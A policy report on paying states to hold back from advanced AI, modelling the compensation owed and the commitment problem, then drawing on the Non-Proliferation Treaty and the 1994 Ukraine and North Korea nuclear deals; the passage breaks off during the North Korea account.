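# Sharing AI gains with states that hold back from advanced AI

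## What holding back costs, and what a payment would have to cover

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), benefit sharing means deliberate efforts to spread the gains from AI across borders. Many calls for it concern economic development, since poorer countries may otherwise wait a long time for those gains. Some proposals also tie sharing to restraint, meaning a state's decision not to develop or deploy some class of advanced AI, or to delay doing so. Under these proposals, states that press ahead would give something of value to states that hold back. This is meant to reduce what states lose by holding back, so that fewer governments feel forced to keep up with the fastest.

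States have made bargains of this kind before. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most of the world's states renounced nuclear weapons, partly in return for a promise of help with civilian nuclear technology. Rich countries later paid poorer ones to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. AI adds a further difficulty because it could make the payer far richer and stronger than the state it is paying, perhaps within a few years. The recipient would then need a larger payment to keep holding back, and would have reason to doubt that the payments will continue.

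### Two states, one of which holds back

Suppose one state (the adopting state) deploys advanced AI throughout its economy and grows quickly, while its neighbour (the non-adopting state) holds back because it fears accidents or misuse. The neighbour loses the extra income it would have earned with the same technology. It also loses power relative to the adopting state, even if its own living standards keep rising, because a larger economy can support larger armed forces, more research and more generous offers to third countries.

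The Industrial Revolution had both effects on countries that industrialized late, and historians call the resulting gap the Great Divergence. The US Council of Economic Advisers raised the prospect of a second one in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026).

How far the balance of power could shift depends on whether an early lead makes further growth faster. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative size stays the same. But once machines can do all the work, an economy can turn output directly into more workers. Growth may then speed up as the economy gets bigger, so the larger economy pulls further ahead. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) estimates that a rise comparable to Britain's during the Industrial Revolution would take the United States from about a quarter of world output to about 70%. Trade and copying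 work against such a lead, and the paper tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow everyone else only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, found similarly mixed results in a model of two competing blocs, run thousands of times under different assumptions. In some runs, imitation and slow investment eroded the lead. In others, the leader's profits paid for more hardware, wider use of AI improved the AI, and a modest head start grew into extreme dominance. Sytsma assumed that AI can fully replace human labour and that it works safely, so the model leaves out the dangers that might lead a state to hold back.

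### What the payer could hand over

A transfer is anything of value given in return for restraint. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, sort the possibilities into three forms:

- **AI resources**, such as chips, data and trained staff. Several governments could set up a common pool of computing power, much as European states share the particle accelerators at CERN.
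- **Access to AI systems** that the adopting state has already built. The US Export-Import Bank, for instance, lends to poorer countries that want to buy American AI, although it authorized less than $8 million for this between January 2020 and September 2023.
- **Financial proceeds.** An international fund could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends.

The right form of payment depends on what the recipient has given up. A state that has agreed not to build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) can still use someone else's, so access may replace most of what it lost. If it has also agreed not to deploy such systems, access is useless to it or breaks the agreement. Chips are awkward in both cases because a state can use them to build what it promised not to build. Money doesn't carry that risk and is the easiest form to value. Dennis and colleagues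 point out that recipients can spend it on anything, which may make it worth more to them than goods of equal cost.

### The price, worked as an illustration

Let the adopting state start with output A0 and grow at a rate a, while the non-adopting state starts with R0 and grows at a slower rate r. Assume that the second state would also have grown at a if it had adopted. After t years its output is R0(1+r)^t, where it could have been R0(1+a)^t. The difference is its forgone income. Dividing that by the adopting state's output, A0(1+a)^t, gives the share of the payer's output that would make the recipient whole in that year:

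share = (R0/A0) · [1 − ((1+r)/(1+a))^t]

For example, if the adopting state grows by 20% a year and the other by 2% a year for ten years, the term in square brackets is 0.80. A state one tenth the size of the payer would then need about 8% of the payer's output, and a state of equal size would need about 80%.

Twenty percent is a high figure, and economists disagree widely about how likely anything near it is. The scenarios in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) run from an extra 0.12% a year, based on work by the economist Daron Acemoglu, to growth of 30% a year, which the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks possible by the end of the decade. The gap between such forecasts approaches a quadrillion dollars by 2035, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*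 (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed economists, AI specialists and forecasters with strong track records between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in each group expected US growth of about 2.5% a year around 2030. When asked to suppose that AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median economist still put growth in the late 2040s at only 3.5% a year, and the median AI specialist at 5.3%. Respondents disagreed more about what such AI would do to an economy than about how soon it will arrive. Theorists who assume full automation get much larger numbers. Trammell and Korinek conclude that machines able to produce more machines would raise growth dramatically. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues simulated an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of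 the work in other sectors, and growth headed towards infinity within six years.

The cost of holding back depends on these forecasts. The table keeps the non-adopting state's growth rate at 2% and the period at ten years. Its two lower rates for adopting states are the survey medians for rapid AI progress, used here to give a sense of scale.

| Payer's growth per year | Share of payer's output owed to a state one tenth its size | Share owed to a state of equal size |
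|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 1.4% | 14% |
| 5.3% | 2.7% | 27% |
| 20% | 8.0% | 80% |
| 30% | 9.1% | 91% |

Small states would cost less to compensate than large ones. If a state's economy were one tenth the size of the payer's, the payer would never owe it more than a tenth of the payer's own output, however fast the payer grew. But even 8% of output is a huge sum by the standards of foreign aid. The United Nations target for aid is 0.7% of national income, and Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded it in 2023.

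Paying a state of equal size to hold back leaves the payer no better off than if both had held back. At 20% growth, the payer's economy grows sixfold, but it hands over 80% of that output and keeps about 1.2 times what it started with. The recipient ends up with six times its starting income, so each state would rather be the one that holds back. In general, the payer's gain over a world in which both hold back is (A0 − R0) · [(1+a)^t − (1+r)^t], where A0 and R0 are the payer's and recipient's starting outputs, a and r are their growth rates, and t is the number of years. This gain falls to zero as the recipient's size approaches the payer's. Paying ten states that are each a tenth of the payer's size costs as much as paying one peer. A lone adopting state with a quarter of world output would owe the rest of the world about 2.4 times everything it produced.

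The formula also affects how the contract should be written. If the payer's output starts at 100 and the small state's at 10, the small state's output falls 1.8 short of what it could have been in the first year and nearly 50 short in the tenth. A fixed annual payment of 1.8 would cover less than 4% of the tenth year's loss. A percentage of the payer's output keeps pace with growth much better, but the 1.5% that would cover the first year's loss would still cover less than a fifth of the tenth year's. The share therefore has to rise over time or start close to its ceiling of 10%.

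Safety and trade can both reduce the payment. A state that holds back presumably does so to be safer, so it needs no compensation for the income it would willingly give up for that safety. If it would give up a fifth of its potential income, the payment in the ten-year example drops from 8% to 6%. But this reduction applies only to dangers that the state's own restraint removes. An accident or an engineered disease that starts in the adopting state can still cross the border. Trade also lets the non-adopting state buy cheaper goods from its neighbour and copy inventions unrelated to AI. If that raised its growth from 2% to 10%, the payment would fall to just under 6%.

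### Income can be replaced more easily than power

Suppose the payer covers the full cost. After ten years the small state has the income it would have had with AI, and the payer's income after the transfer is about nine times as large, down slightly from ten times at the start. But the payer's factories, laboratories and data centres now produce about fifty times what the small state's do. The small state could in principle use the money to make up some of the difference, but it would have to buy advanced weapons and computing in a market that the payer may control, and the payer can refuse to sell.

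International relations scholars have long debated how much a government should care if others gain more than it does, a dispute known as the relative-gains debate. Joseph Grieco, in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), argued that states have no higher authority to protect them and a partner may later become an enemy, so they judge a deal partly by what the other side gets. He wrote a state's satisfaction as U = V − k(W − V), where V is its own gain, W is its partner's, and k measures how much it minds the gap. If k is large enough, a state will refuse a deal that makes it richer when its partner would gain more.

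Duncan Snidal replied in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that this reasoning applies most strongly when only two states matter. With more states, one that refuses a good deal with a partner falls behind all the others who accept, so the worry about gaps quickly weakens. Robert Powell, in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), moved the argument away from what states want. In his model, states care only about their own gains, and a gap becomes a problem when the side that is ahead can use it to gain from war. If that side would lose more by fighting than it gained, the gap does not prevent cooperation.

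For AI bargains, Snidal's argument suggests that a small country with many possible partners could reasonably take the money. It is less reassuring for the United States and China, since each is concerned above all with the other. Powell's version depends on how readily an economic lead in AI would give a state the ability to coerce others with little loss to itself, which nobody yet knows. If it would do so easily, a state may refuse to sign even when the payment would replace all of its lost income. The likely payers also care about their relative position. The Council of Economic Advisers describes US policy as laying the groundwork for American dominance in AI, an aim that is hard to reconcile with paying to keep a rival level with the United States.

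### Why the payer might stop paying

Dennis and colleagues note that if a state believes a promise to share the gains from AI, it may do better by cutting its own AI investment and collecting its share than by entering a risky race. The difficulty is making the promise believable. The state has to expect that keeping it will still be in the promiser's interest when payment is due.

The standard account of why states fight when they could settle comes from the political scientist James Fearon. States at odds usually have some settlement that both would prefer to what Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, calls "a risky and costly fight". One reason they still fight is that they hide what they know about their own strength and resolve. The other is the commitment problem: a deal that both sides would prefer fails because one of them will later have reason to break it, and no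 authority above them can enforce it. Fearon's leading example is preventive war. A declining state may attack a rising one that has offered generous terms, because nothing binds the rising state to those terms once it is stronger. On this view, growth alone does not cause the war, because the two could settle if the rising state could bind itself. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war.

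The same logic can make a deal to pay for restraint fail, even if no one goes to war. The payer promises a growing share of its output for as long as the other state holds back. Early on it has good reason to pay, because the recipient could still change its mind and become a serious competitor. Ten years later, in the example above, the annual bill equals half the payer's original economy, and the recipient's economy is one fiftieth the size of the payer's. The recipient can still threaten to build AI, but it would be starting very late. Its leverage, meaning its ability to punish a broken promise, has shrunk while the payer's temptation to break the promise has grown. A recipient that sees this coming may refuse the deal at the outset and develop AI itself.

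Ordinary growth rarely creates the problem on this scale. If an economy ten times the size of its neighbour grows at 3% a year while the neighbour grows at 2%, it will be about eleven times the size after a decade, and the neighbour will have plenty of time to notice a missed payment and respond. If the larger economy grows at 20% instead, the ratio passes fifty in the same period. In Sytsma's simulations, measures that a lagging bloc takes while the gap is small work far better than stronger ones taken later. Game theorists have since stated exactly how large a shift in power must be before no series of payments can sustain a bargain.

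A broken promise would also hurt the recipient more than never having had a deal. If the payments stopped in year ten, the small state would lose about 80% of its income at once, after a decade of budgeting around the money and not building its own AI industry. Dennis and colleagues warn that withdrawn benefits could leave recipients more vulnerable than before, and that international promises often lack strong enforcement.

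One remedy is to pay in advance, but the payer would then owe the money before most of the growth has happened. The shortfalls over the ten years add up to about twice the payer's starting annual output, and to more than half of that output even when future sums are discounted at 20% a year. The payer would have to borrow against gains that many economists do not expect to arrive. It would also take on the risk of default, since the recipient could keep the money and build the AI anyway.

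## The Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of peaceful nuclear technology

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, is the largest bargain of this kind so far. States that renounced nuclear weapons under it were promised help with civilian nuclear technology for electricity, medicine and farming. The treaty's five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) also promised to negotiate towards giving up their own weapons.

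### From secrecy to a treaty

After the Second World War the United States tried to keep nuclear technology to itself. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the whole programme secret and, according to the Arms Control Association, effectively banned the release of sensitive data even on industrial uses. But the Soviet Union tested a bomb three years later. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower instead proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology through a new international agency. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote and inspect peaceful uses of the technology.

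In a series of essays, the peace researcher Sophia Hatz and a co-author describe the programme as a grand bargain in which countries accepted oversight and limits on weapons work in exchange for technology and expertise. It was also a Cold War strategy to strengthen American technological leadership and contain Soviet influence.

The programme also helped some recipients start developing nuclear weapons. In 1955 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the next year the United States provided 21 tons of heavy water to run it. The reactor's design was ideal for making weapons-grade plutonium, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, and India used plutonium from it in its first nuclear test in 1974. President John F. Kennedy had already warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s.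 Carl Robichaud recalls that forecast in a 2023 essay for Asterisk magazine on why so few states acquired nuclear weapons.

The Soviet Union shared the worry, and in 1965 it and the United States each tabled a first draft treaty that did little more than ban the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments without such weapons objected that they would carry nearly all the obligations. India wanted the nuclear powers to limit their own arsenals, while West Germany and Italy feared that inspections would handicap their civilian nuclear industries. A joint draft in August 1967 recognized a right to civilian nuclear energy but did not oblige anyone to share the technology. Mexico then proposed requiring both sharing and disarmament talks, and weaker versions of its proposals became parts of Articles IV and VI.

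### What each side must do

| Article | Who owes the duty | The duty | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | States without nuclear weapons | Never make or acquire them, or seek help in making them | IAEA inspectors |
| III | States without nuclear weapons, and all exporters | Accept inspection of all civilian nuclear material; export only under inspection | The IAEA, whose board can refer a breach to the UN Security Council |
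| IV | All parties, above all those able to help | Facilitate the exchange of civilian nuclear technology and help to develop its uses | Nobody |
| VI | All parties, in practice the nuclear-weapon states | Negotiate in good faith towards an end to the arms race and disarmament | Nobody, apart from a review conference every five years |

The first paragraph of Article IV recognizes an "inalienable right" to civilian nuclear energy, as long as a state's use complies with the treaty's ban on weapons. In the second paragraph, all parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. States "in a position to do so" must also help develop peaceful uses, with particular regard to poorer countries. The article doesn't specify which technology suppliers must provide, how much, or by when.

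The drafters deliberately left out explicit rights to fuel-making technology and duties to supply fuel. *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* (Goodman, 2026) describes several proposed amendments that would have included them, none of which was adopted. The United States told the other negotiators that the article would not override its export laws or patents, or compel any supplier to sell. Goodman, a retired State Department official, reads the text as giving states a right to take part in nuclear trade but no right to any particular item.

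The treaty is just as vague about what recipients may do with the technology. Enrichment raises the concentration of the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel, and the plutonium can also be used for either power or bombs. The treaty mentions neither process, but according to Goodman, it generally permits both as long as they do not serve weapons, so a state can come close to a bomb without breaking the rules. Sokolski (2010), in *Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, argued for a narrower reading. Under this reading, the right should cover only activities that bring a real economic benefit and that inspectors can monitor well enough to catch a diversion in time, and making nuclear fuel often meets neither condition.

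Sokolski cites Article V as a precedent for changing how states read the treaty. Under that article, the nuclear powers would share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. Governments wrote this into the treaty before anyone knew whether those benefits had any value. Engineers in the 1960s hoped to dig canals and mines with the explosions, but it later became clear that cleaning up the radioactive debris would cost more than using ordinary explosives, and no state ever asked for the service.

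### What the suppliers delivered

The IAEA spent $2.5 million on technical assistance in 1968 and $156 million in 2024. Goodman calculates that this is about 50% more than rising prices, population and membership would explain. The money pays for work such as radiation therapy for cancer and the sterilization of insect pests. Donors gave extra for projects in countries that had joined the treaty, to show that membership had tangible benefits. Even so, the 2024 total was less than $1 million for each of the treaty's 191 parties.

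Most nuclear cooperation takes place through government agreements and company contracts. The number of countries with nuclear power has grown from six in 1968 to 31 today. These countries mostly paid for their reactors. Much of what Article IV gave them was therefore permission to buy, and the suppliers earned money by keeping the treaty's promise.

India's 1974 nuclear test showed that a country outside the treaty could turn civilian help into a bomb. In response, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its guidelines, published in 1977, go beyond what the treaty requires and place the strictest controls on enrichment and reprocessing. *Supply to Deny* (Gibbons, 2019) recounts how most major suppliers also began to insist that their customers join non-proliferation agreements. Developing countries complained, and still do, that export controls infringe Article IV. They have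 no body to appeal to, because the article doesn't specify what suppliers owe.

The suppliers also made exceptions when other interests were at stake. In 2005 the United States began negotiating civilian nuclear cooperation with India, which had never joined the treaty and had tested nuclear weapons again in 1998. This cooperation would give India much of what other states had received for forgoing nuclear weapons. Sokolski writes that Pakistan, Israel and North Korea then called for similar treatment.

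In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed a new trade in which countries that gave up enrichment and reprocessing would get reliable access to reactor fuel. Australia, Canada, South Africa, Argentina, Jordan and Iran were among those unwilling to give up the option. Some governments suspected that the proposal was an attempt to take away a right they already had.

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) did accept such a trade in 2009. In its cooperation agreement with the United States, it promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel on its own territory, and the United States may end cooperation if it does. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* treats the deal as the first "gold standard" agreement. A South Korean consortium then built four reactors using some American technology, and they now supply about a quarter of the country's electricity.

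The exchange here is much clearer than in Article IV. The UAE gave up a specific activity in return for access to a specific industry. It had no enrichment plant or workforce, so it was giving up little. It can also ask to renegotiate its terms if the United States offers more generous ones to another Middle Eastern state.

### Whether the offer of technology caused restraint

The political scientist Dane Swango has argued that the treaty was never a real exchange of technology for restraint. Much in the record supports him. The United States had been sharing reactors for over a decade before the treaty, with countries that had promised much less. During the talks, it made clear that Article IV would not force any supplier to sell. States could also get the technology without joining, which makes it hard to see the technology as a reward for joining. Brazil, which had refused to join, signed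 a deal with West Germany in 1975 that included enrichment and reprocessing technology.

Gibbons, however, studied how individual governments decided whether to join the NPT and related agreements, and found that supplying nuclear technology was an effective way to persuade them. She argues that statistical studies of the dangers of nuclear aid overlook this benefit. A state that joins strengthens the whole system and has more to lose if it later decides to build weapons.

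The two accounts may fit different periods. In 1968 a country could get reactors without joining the treaty, so there was little exchange. There was more after 1974, when suppliers began to require membership. By Robichaud's figures, the treaty grew from 46 members to 91 by 1975. The suppliers did not publish their joint guidelines until two years later, so those conditions cannot explain the first wave of members.

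Many members of the treaty had no plans for a bomb and gave up little by signing. Robichaud thinks that most states weighed the costs and benefits of nuclear weapons and decided against them. He attributes this mainly to security guarantees from the superpowers, export controls, the threat of sanctions or force, and a growing norm against the bomb. Civilian technology is not among these four main causes, and he compares the early treaty to a white picket fence that marked a boundary without stopping anyone. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and we cannot observe how many would have them without Article IV. Gibbons's evidence concerns why states signed the treaty, and is less useful for judging whether they would otherwise have built weapons.

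### Civilian aid and the spread of weapons

Technology given in return for a promise can do more harm than good if it helps the recipient break that promise. Political scientists have tested whether nuclear aid helped recipients do this, and their findings depend partly on which kind of aid they count.

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) assembled data on more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. The pattern held even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. Fuhrmann added short case studies of India and Pakistan, and concluded that no form of nuclear assistance is safe from misuse.

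Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) studied a narrower group of transfers, the sensitive materials and technology that directly help states make weapons, and found that these too made proliferation more likely. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) studied technical aid from the IAEA, whose inspectors also guard against the spread of nuclear weapons. It found that states that received help with the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enrichment and reprocessing, were more likely to seek weapons.

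All three studies have difficulty isolating the effect of civilian aid, because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for such aid. Researchers can control for security threats and wealth, but they cannot measure what a leader privately plans.

However, Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that countries that had or were building nuclear power stations were not significantly more likely to pursue weapons. Among states with weapons programmes, those that also had energy programmes were not significantly more likely to succeed. Miller agrees that power stations make a bomb technically easier to build. He argues that they also make it politically harder, because foreign purchases, visible sites and regular inspections give intelligence agencies more chances to spot a secret programme, and because a country with a nuclear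 industry has more to lose from sanctions.

Miller's and Fuhrmann's results can both be true, because a country can sign many cooperation agreements without building a single power station. Together, the studies suggest that the greatest danger comes from transferring the skills and equipment for making bomb material, while a large, visible industry that depends on foreign supplies may discourage its owner from seeking weapons. In Miller's account, suppliers have leverage because they can cut off a customer that cheats. The customer has no similar leverage over a supplier that delivers less than it promised.

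### The promise to disarm

Article VI covers the stronger side's own weapons. In it, the nuclear-weapon states undertook to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but they accepted no deadline. Arsenals grew for most of the next two decades, and the United States and the Soviet Union were still aiming 57,000 weapons at each other when the Cold War ended, according to Robichaud.

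Large cuts followed. Sokolski estimated that the United States, its allies and Russia had fewer than 10,000 nuclear weapons deployed in 2010, down from over 75,000, though thousands more remained in storage. The cuts came mostly from agreements between Washington and Moscow, once each had its own reasons to want fewer weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, has now expired without a replacement.

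States without nuclear weapons once had some leverage because the treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely in return for a set of political commitments that included a treaty banning nuclear tests. The members without nuclear weapons thus gave up their one scheduled chance to withhold renewal before the members with nuclear weapons had met their commitments. Governments finished the test-ban treaty the following year, but it has still not entered into force.

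Non-nuclear members' remaining options are weak. A member may leave on three months' notice, as North Korea did in 2003, but leaving would endanger most members because their neighbours might leave too. The Marshall Islands, where the United States once tested nuclear bombs, sued nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice in 2014 for failing to negotiate nuclear disarmament. Two years later the court dismissed the cases it had taken up, without ruling on whether anyone had broken the promise to negotiate.

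Frustration over disarmament surfaced again at the 2026 Review Conference in New York, which ended on 22 May. It was the third conference in a row to end without an agreed outcome. The immediate cause was a dispute over a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Conference president Do Hung Viet of Vietnam decided not to submit the draft for adoption.

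Even if the conference had reached agreement, the states without nuclear weapons would have gained little new on disarmament. The five nuclear-weapon states disagreed openly about one another's arsenals, yet Flatoff and Kimball found that they worked together to strip specific commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists a pledge on no first use, a successor to New START and criticism of expanding arsenals among the items removed or weakened. The draft also lost the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. A majority saved the call to ratify the test-ban treaty.

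According to the think tank BASIC, the failure shows that governments increasingly treat the treaty's obligations as separate from one another. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* (2026) stresses that states without nuclear weapons accepted their limits alongside an assurance that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament. Those limits are still legally binding. The next review conference is due in 2031.

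### How far the comparison with AI holds

Several proposals for governing AI borrow from this history, including plans for a coalition that would share AI chips with members who accept limits. Critics doubt that the nuclear bargain would work for AI, and their first objection is that nobody can say where the dangerous part of AI begins. Bombs need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so suppliers can sell a power station while withholding the plants that make those materials. In their essays on Atoms for Peace, Hatz and her co-author find no obvious AI equivalent of "weapons-grade" material. Robichaud adds that separating military from civilian use would not solve the problem, because safety researchers also fear civilian systems that escape human control. An adopting state that shares a powerful model may therefore be sharing the capability that the recipient agreed to forgo.

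Hatz and her co-author suggest basing the limit on specific abilities. Under what they call if-then commitments, developers could continue work until tests detected an ability that the parties had named in advance as dangerous. This would give a bargain the threshold it lacks, provided the tests can detect the ability in time.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues more broadly against the comparison. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, whereas AI has uses in almost every industry. This affects how much compensation a state needs for holding back. A country that gave up nuclear weapons lost no economic growth and could still build power stations. In the previous section's ten-year example, a state that held back from AI needed compensation equal to about 8% of the output of a payer ten times its size. The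 IAEA's entire assistance budget in 2024 was roughly 0.0005% of American output.

The same article argues that AI has no input that suppliers can withhold as they withhold uranium and plutonium. Advanced chips come closest, since a few companies dominate their design and production. But smugglers have moved large numbers of them into China, better algorithms can get more from each chip, and anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews work by Sastry and colleagues, who support chip controls but concede that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that the release of a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel.

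The researcher Mauricio Baker is more hopeful about inspection. After studying successes and failures in nuclear arms control, he concluded that governments might reduce the difficulties of verifying an AI agreement to a level they have handled before, but they would have to focus on hardware and develop the methods in advance. His case is strongest if dangerous AI continues to need large stocks of specialized chips, because inspectors would have little to count if a small, hidden stock became enough.

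Hatz defends the comparison on different grounds. She reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that many of them use it in ways that do not require the two technologies to be alike. Nuclear history supplies concepts for thinking about rivalry, warnings about what failed, and examples of ambitious plans that governments once took seriously. One warning comes from the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to place atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, conclude that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead.

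Robichaud finds the NPT's development encouraging. Its rules were weak at first, and governments strengthened them over about three decades, usually after a shock such as India's nuclear test or the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. This history supports starting an AI agreement before every detail is ready, but only if the parties will have decades to repair it and will still want to.

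The nuclear powers had a lasting reason to want other states to forgo nuclear weapons. Even a poor country with one crude bomb could threaten a superpower, so the United States continued to care about proliferation however rich it became. AI Frontiers contrasts this with AI, whose value usually rises gradually with performance, so that an old system gives its owner far less leverage than an old bomb would. A leading AI state might one day have little to fear from a non-adopting state that started developing AI late, and so little reason to keep sharing its gains. But if a late and modest system could still help someone cause a catastrophe, for example by designing a pathogen, the leading state would have the same reason to keep rewarding restraint as the nuclear suppliers had, even after a large power shift.

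## Ukraine, North Korea and Iran: three nuclear deals that traded restraint for benefits

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered all its non-nuclear members the same general bargain. Ukraine and North Korea negotiated separate deals in 1994, and Iran did so in 2015. Each deal set out what the country would give up and what it would receive. All three later broke down, for different reasons.

### Ukraine, 1994

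When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads, 176 intercontinental missiles and 44 bombers. This was the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal, according to *The Budapest Memorandum* (Cruise, 2026). But Moscow kept the launch codes, so Ukraine could not fire the weapons. Ukrainian factories had built many of the missiles, so the country's engineers might have found a way around the codes, but Ukraine had no plant for making or servicing warheads.

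According to Snopes' *Did Ukraine Give Up Its Nuclear Power Through the Budapest Memorandum?* (2022), in return for giving up nuclear weapons Ukraine wanted security assurances, outside funding to dismantle the missiles, and compensation for the uranium in the warheads, which power stations could use as fuel.

Presidents Bill Clinton, Boris Yeltsin and Leonid Kravchuk agreed the material terms in Moscow in January 1994. Russia would supply Ukraine with reactor fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium, and the United States would advance Russia $60 million towards the cost. The United States also promised Ukraine at least $175 million for dismantling its nuclear forces. The fuel and the first 200 warheads were both due within ten months, so neither side had to hand over everything before receiving anything in return. This part of the deal worked, and the last warheads left for Russia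 by June 1996.

Security was harder to settle. Ukraine wanted guarantees, but Euromaidan Press (2014) explains that none of the nuclear powers would take on anything like an alliance. Instead, the United States, Britain and Russia signed a memorandum with Ukraine in Budapest on 5 December 1994. Its six paragraphs appear in the United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994). In them, the three powers undertook:

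1. to respect Ukraine's "independence and sovereignty and the existing borders";
2. to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against its territory or political independence, and never to use their weapons against it "except in self-defense or otherwise in accordance with the Charter";
3. to refrain from "economic coercion" designed to bend Ukraine to their own interests;
4. to seek immediate help from the UN Security Council if Ukraine became a victim of aggression, or of a threat of aggression, "in which nuclear weapons are used";
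5. not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, unless it attacked them or their allies alongside a nuclear-armed state;
6. to "consult" with Ukraine if a question arose about these commitments.

The first five paragraphs of the Budapest Memorandum all use the verb "reaffirm", because the three powers already had these obligations elsewhere. The only new duty was to consult. The fourth paragraph, which commits the powers to seek Security Council action to help Ukraine, does not cover an attack with conventional weapons, and Russia can veto any such action. The title is also ambiguous, because the English version says "assurances" while the equally valid Russian and Ukrainian versions use a word that normally means "guarantees".

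Russian troops seized Crimea in February 2014. Cruise writes that when Ukraine called for the promised consultations, Russia refused to attend. President Vladimir Putin suggested that the uprising in Kyiv had created a new state, with which Russia had signed nothing. Russia launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022. The United States and Britain sent Ukraine large quantities of weapons but no combat troops. The memorandum did not require them to send either.

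Ukraine had given up its nuclear weapons 18 years before Russia seized Crimea, so Russia was clearly the first to break the deal. Clinton said in 2023 that he regretted his part in persuading Ukraine to disarm. In December 2026, on the anniversary of the Budapest Memorandum, he wrote that Ukrainians had kept their word (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Ukraine kept its word*, 2026).

It is unclear whether the weapons would have deterred Russia. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent, because no other country would give it a meaningful guarantee against Russia. But Ukraine would first have had to gain control of the weapons and learn to maintain them while its economy was collapsing and both Washington and Moscow were trying to stop it.

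### North Korea, 1994

The Agreed Framework between the United States and North Korea ended an 18-month crisis. Inspectors had found signs that North Korea had extracted more plutonium than it admitted. In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and by mid-1994 the Clinton administration was considering air strikes.

Under the deal, North Korea froze its plutonium programme. According to the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), the international consortium set up to carry out the American side of the deal, the freeze covered a small working reactor, a partly built plant for extracting plutonium, and two larger reactors under construction. North Korea also left about 8,000 used fuel rods in storage, monitored by inspectors. The rods held enough plutonium for roughly five bombs.

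In return, North Korea would get two light-water reactors, a type whose fuel is harder to turn into bombs. According to NTI, a nuclear security research group, the reactors would supply about 2,000 megawatts by 2003. To replace the power lost until the first reactor was ready, North Korea would receive 150,000 tons of heavy fuel oil by October 1995 and 500,000 tons a year after that. The United States also promised formal assurances that it would not threaten or attack North Korea with nuclear weapons.

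The deal set out both sides' obligations in stages. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* explains that the freeze came first, and that North Korea would dismantle its old reactors only after later inspections had accounted for all of its nuclear material. North Korea could therefore keep its main bargaining chip until the new reactors were nearly complete.

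The reactors fell years behind schedule. Both were due in 2003, but KEDO did not break ground until August 1997 or pour the first concrete for the reactor buildings until August 2002. Disputes over the South Korean design and over who would pay caused some of the delay. North Korea caused more by landing commandos in South Korea in 1996 and firing a missile over Japan in 1998. Oil deliveries continued but were often late. Congress had to approve the money, and Republicans who disliked the deal had won control of Congress less than three weeks after the signing. Washington also waited until 2000 to lift most of its trade sanctions, although the framework had called for both sides to start reducing trade barriers within three months.

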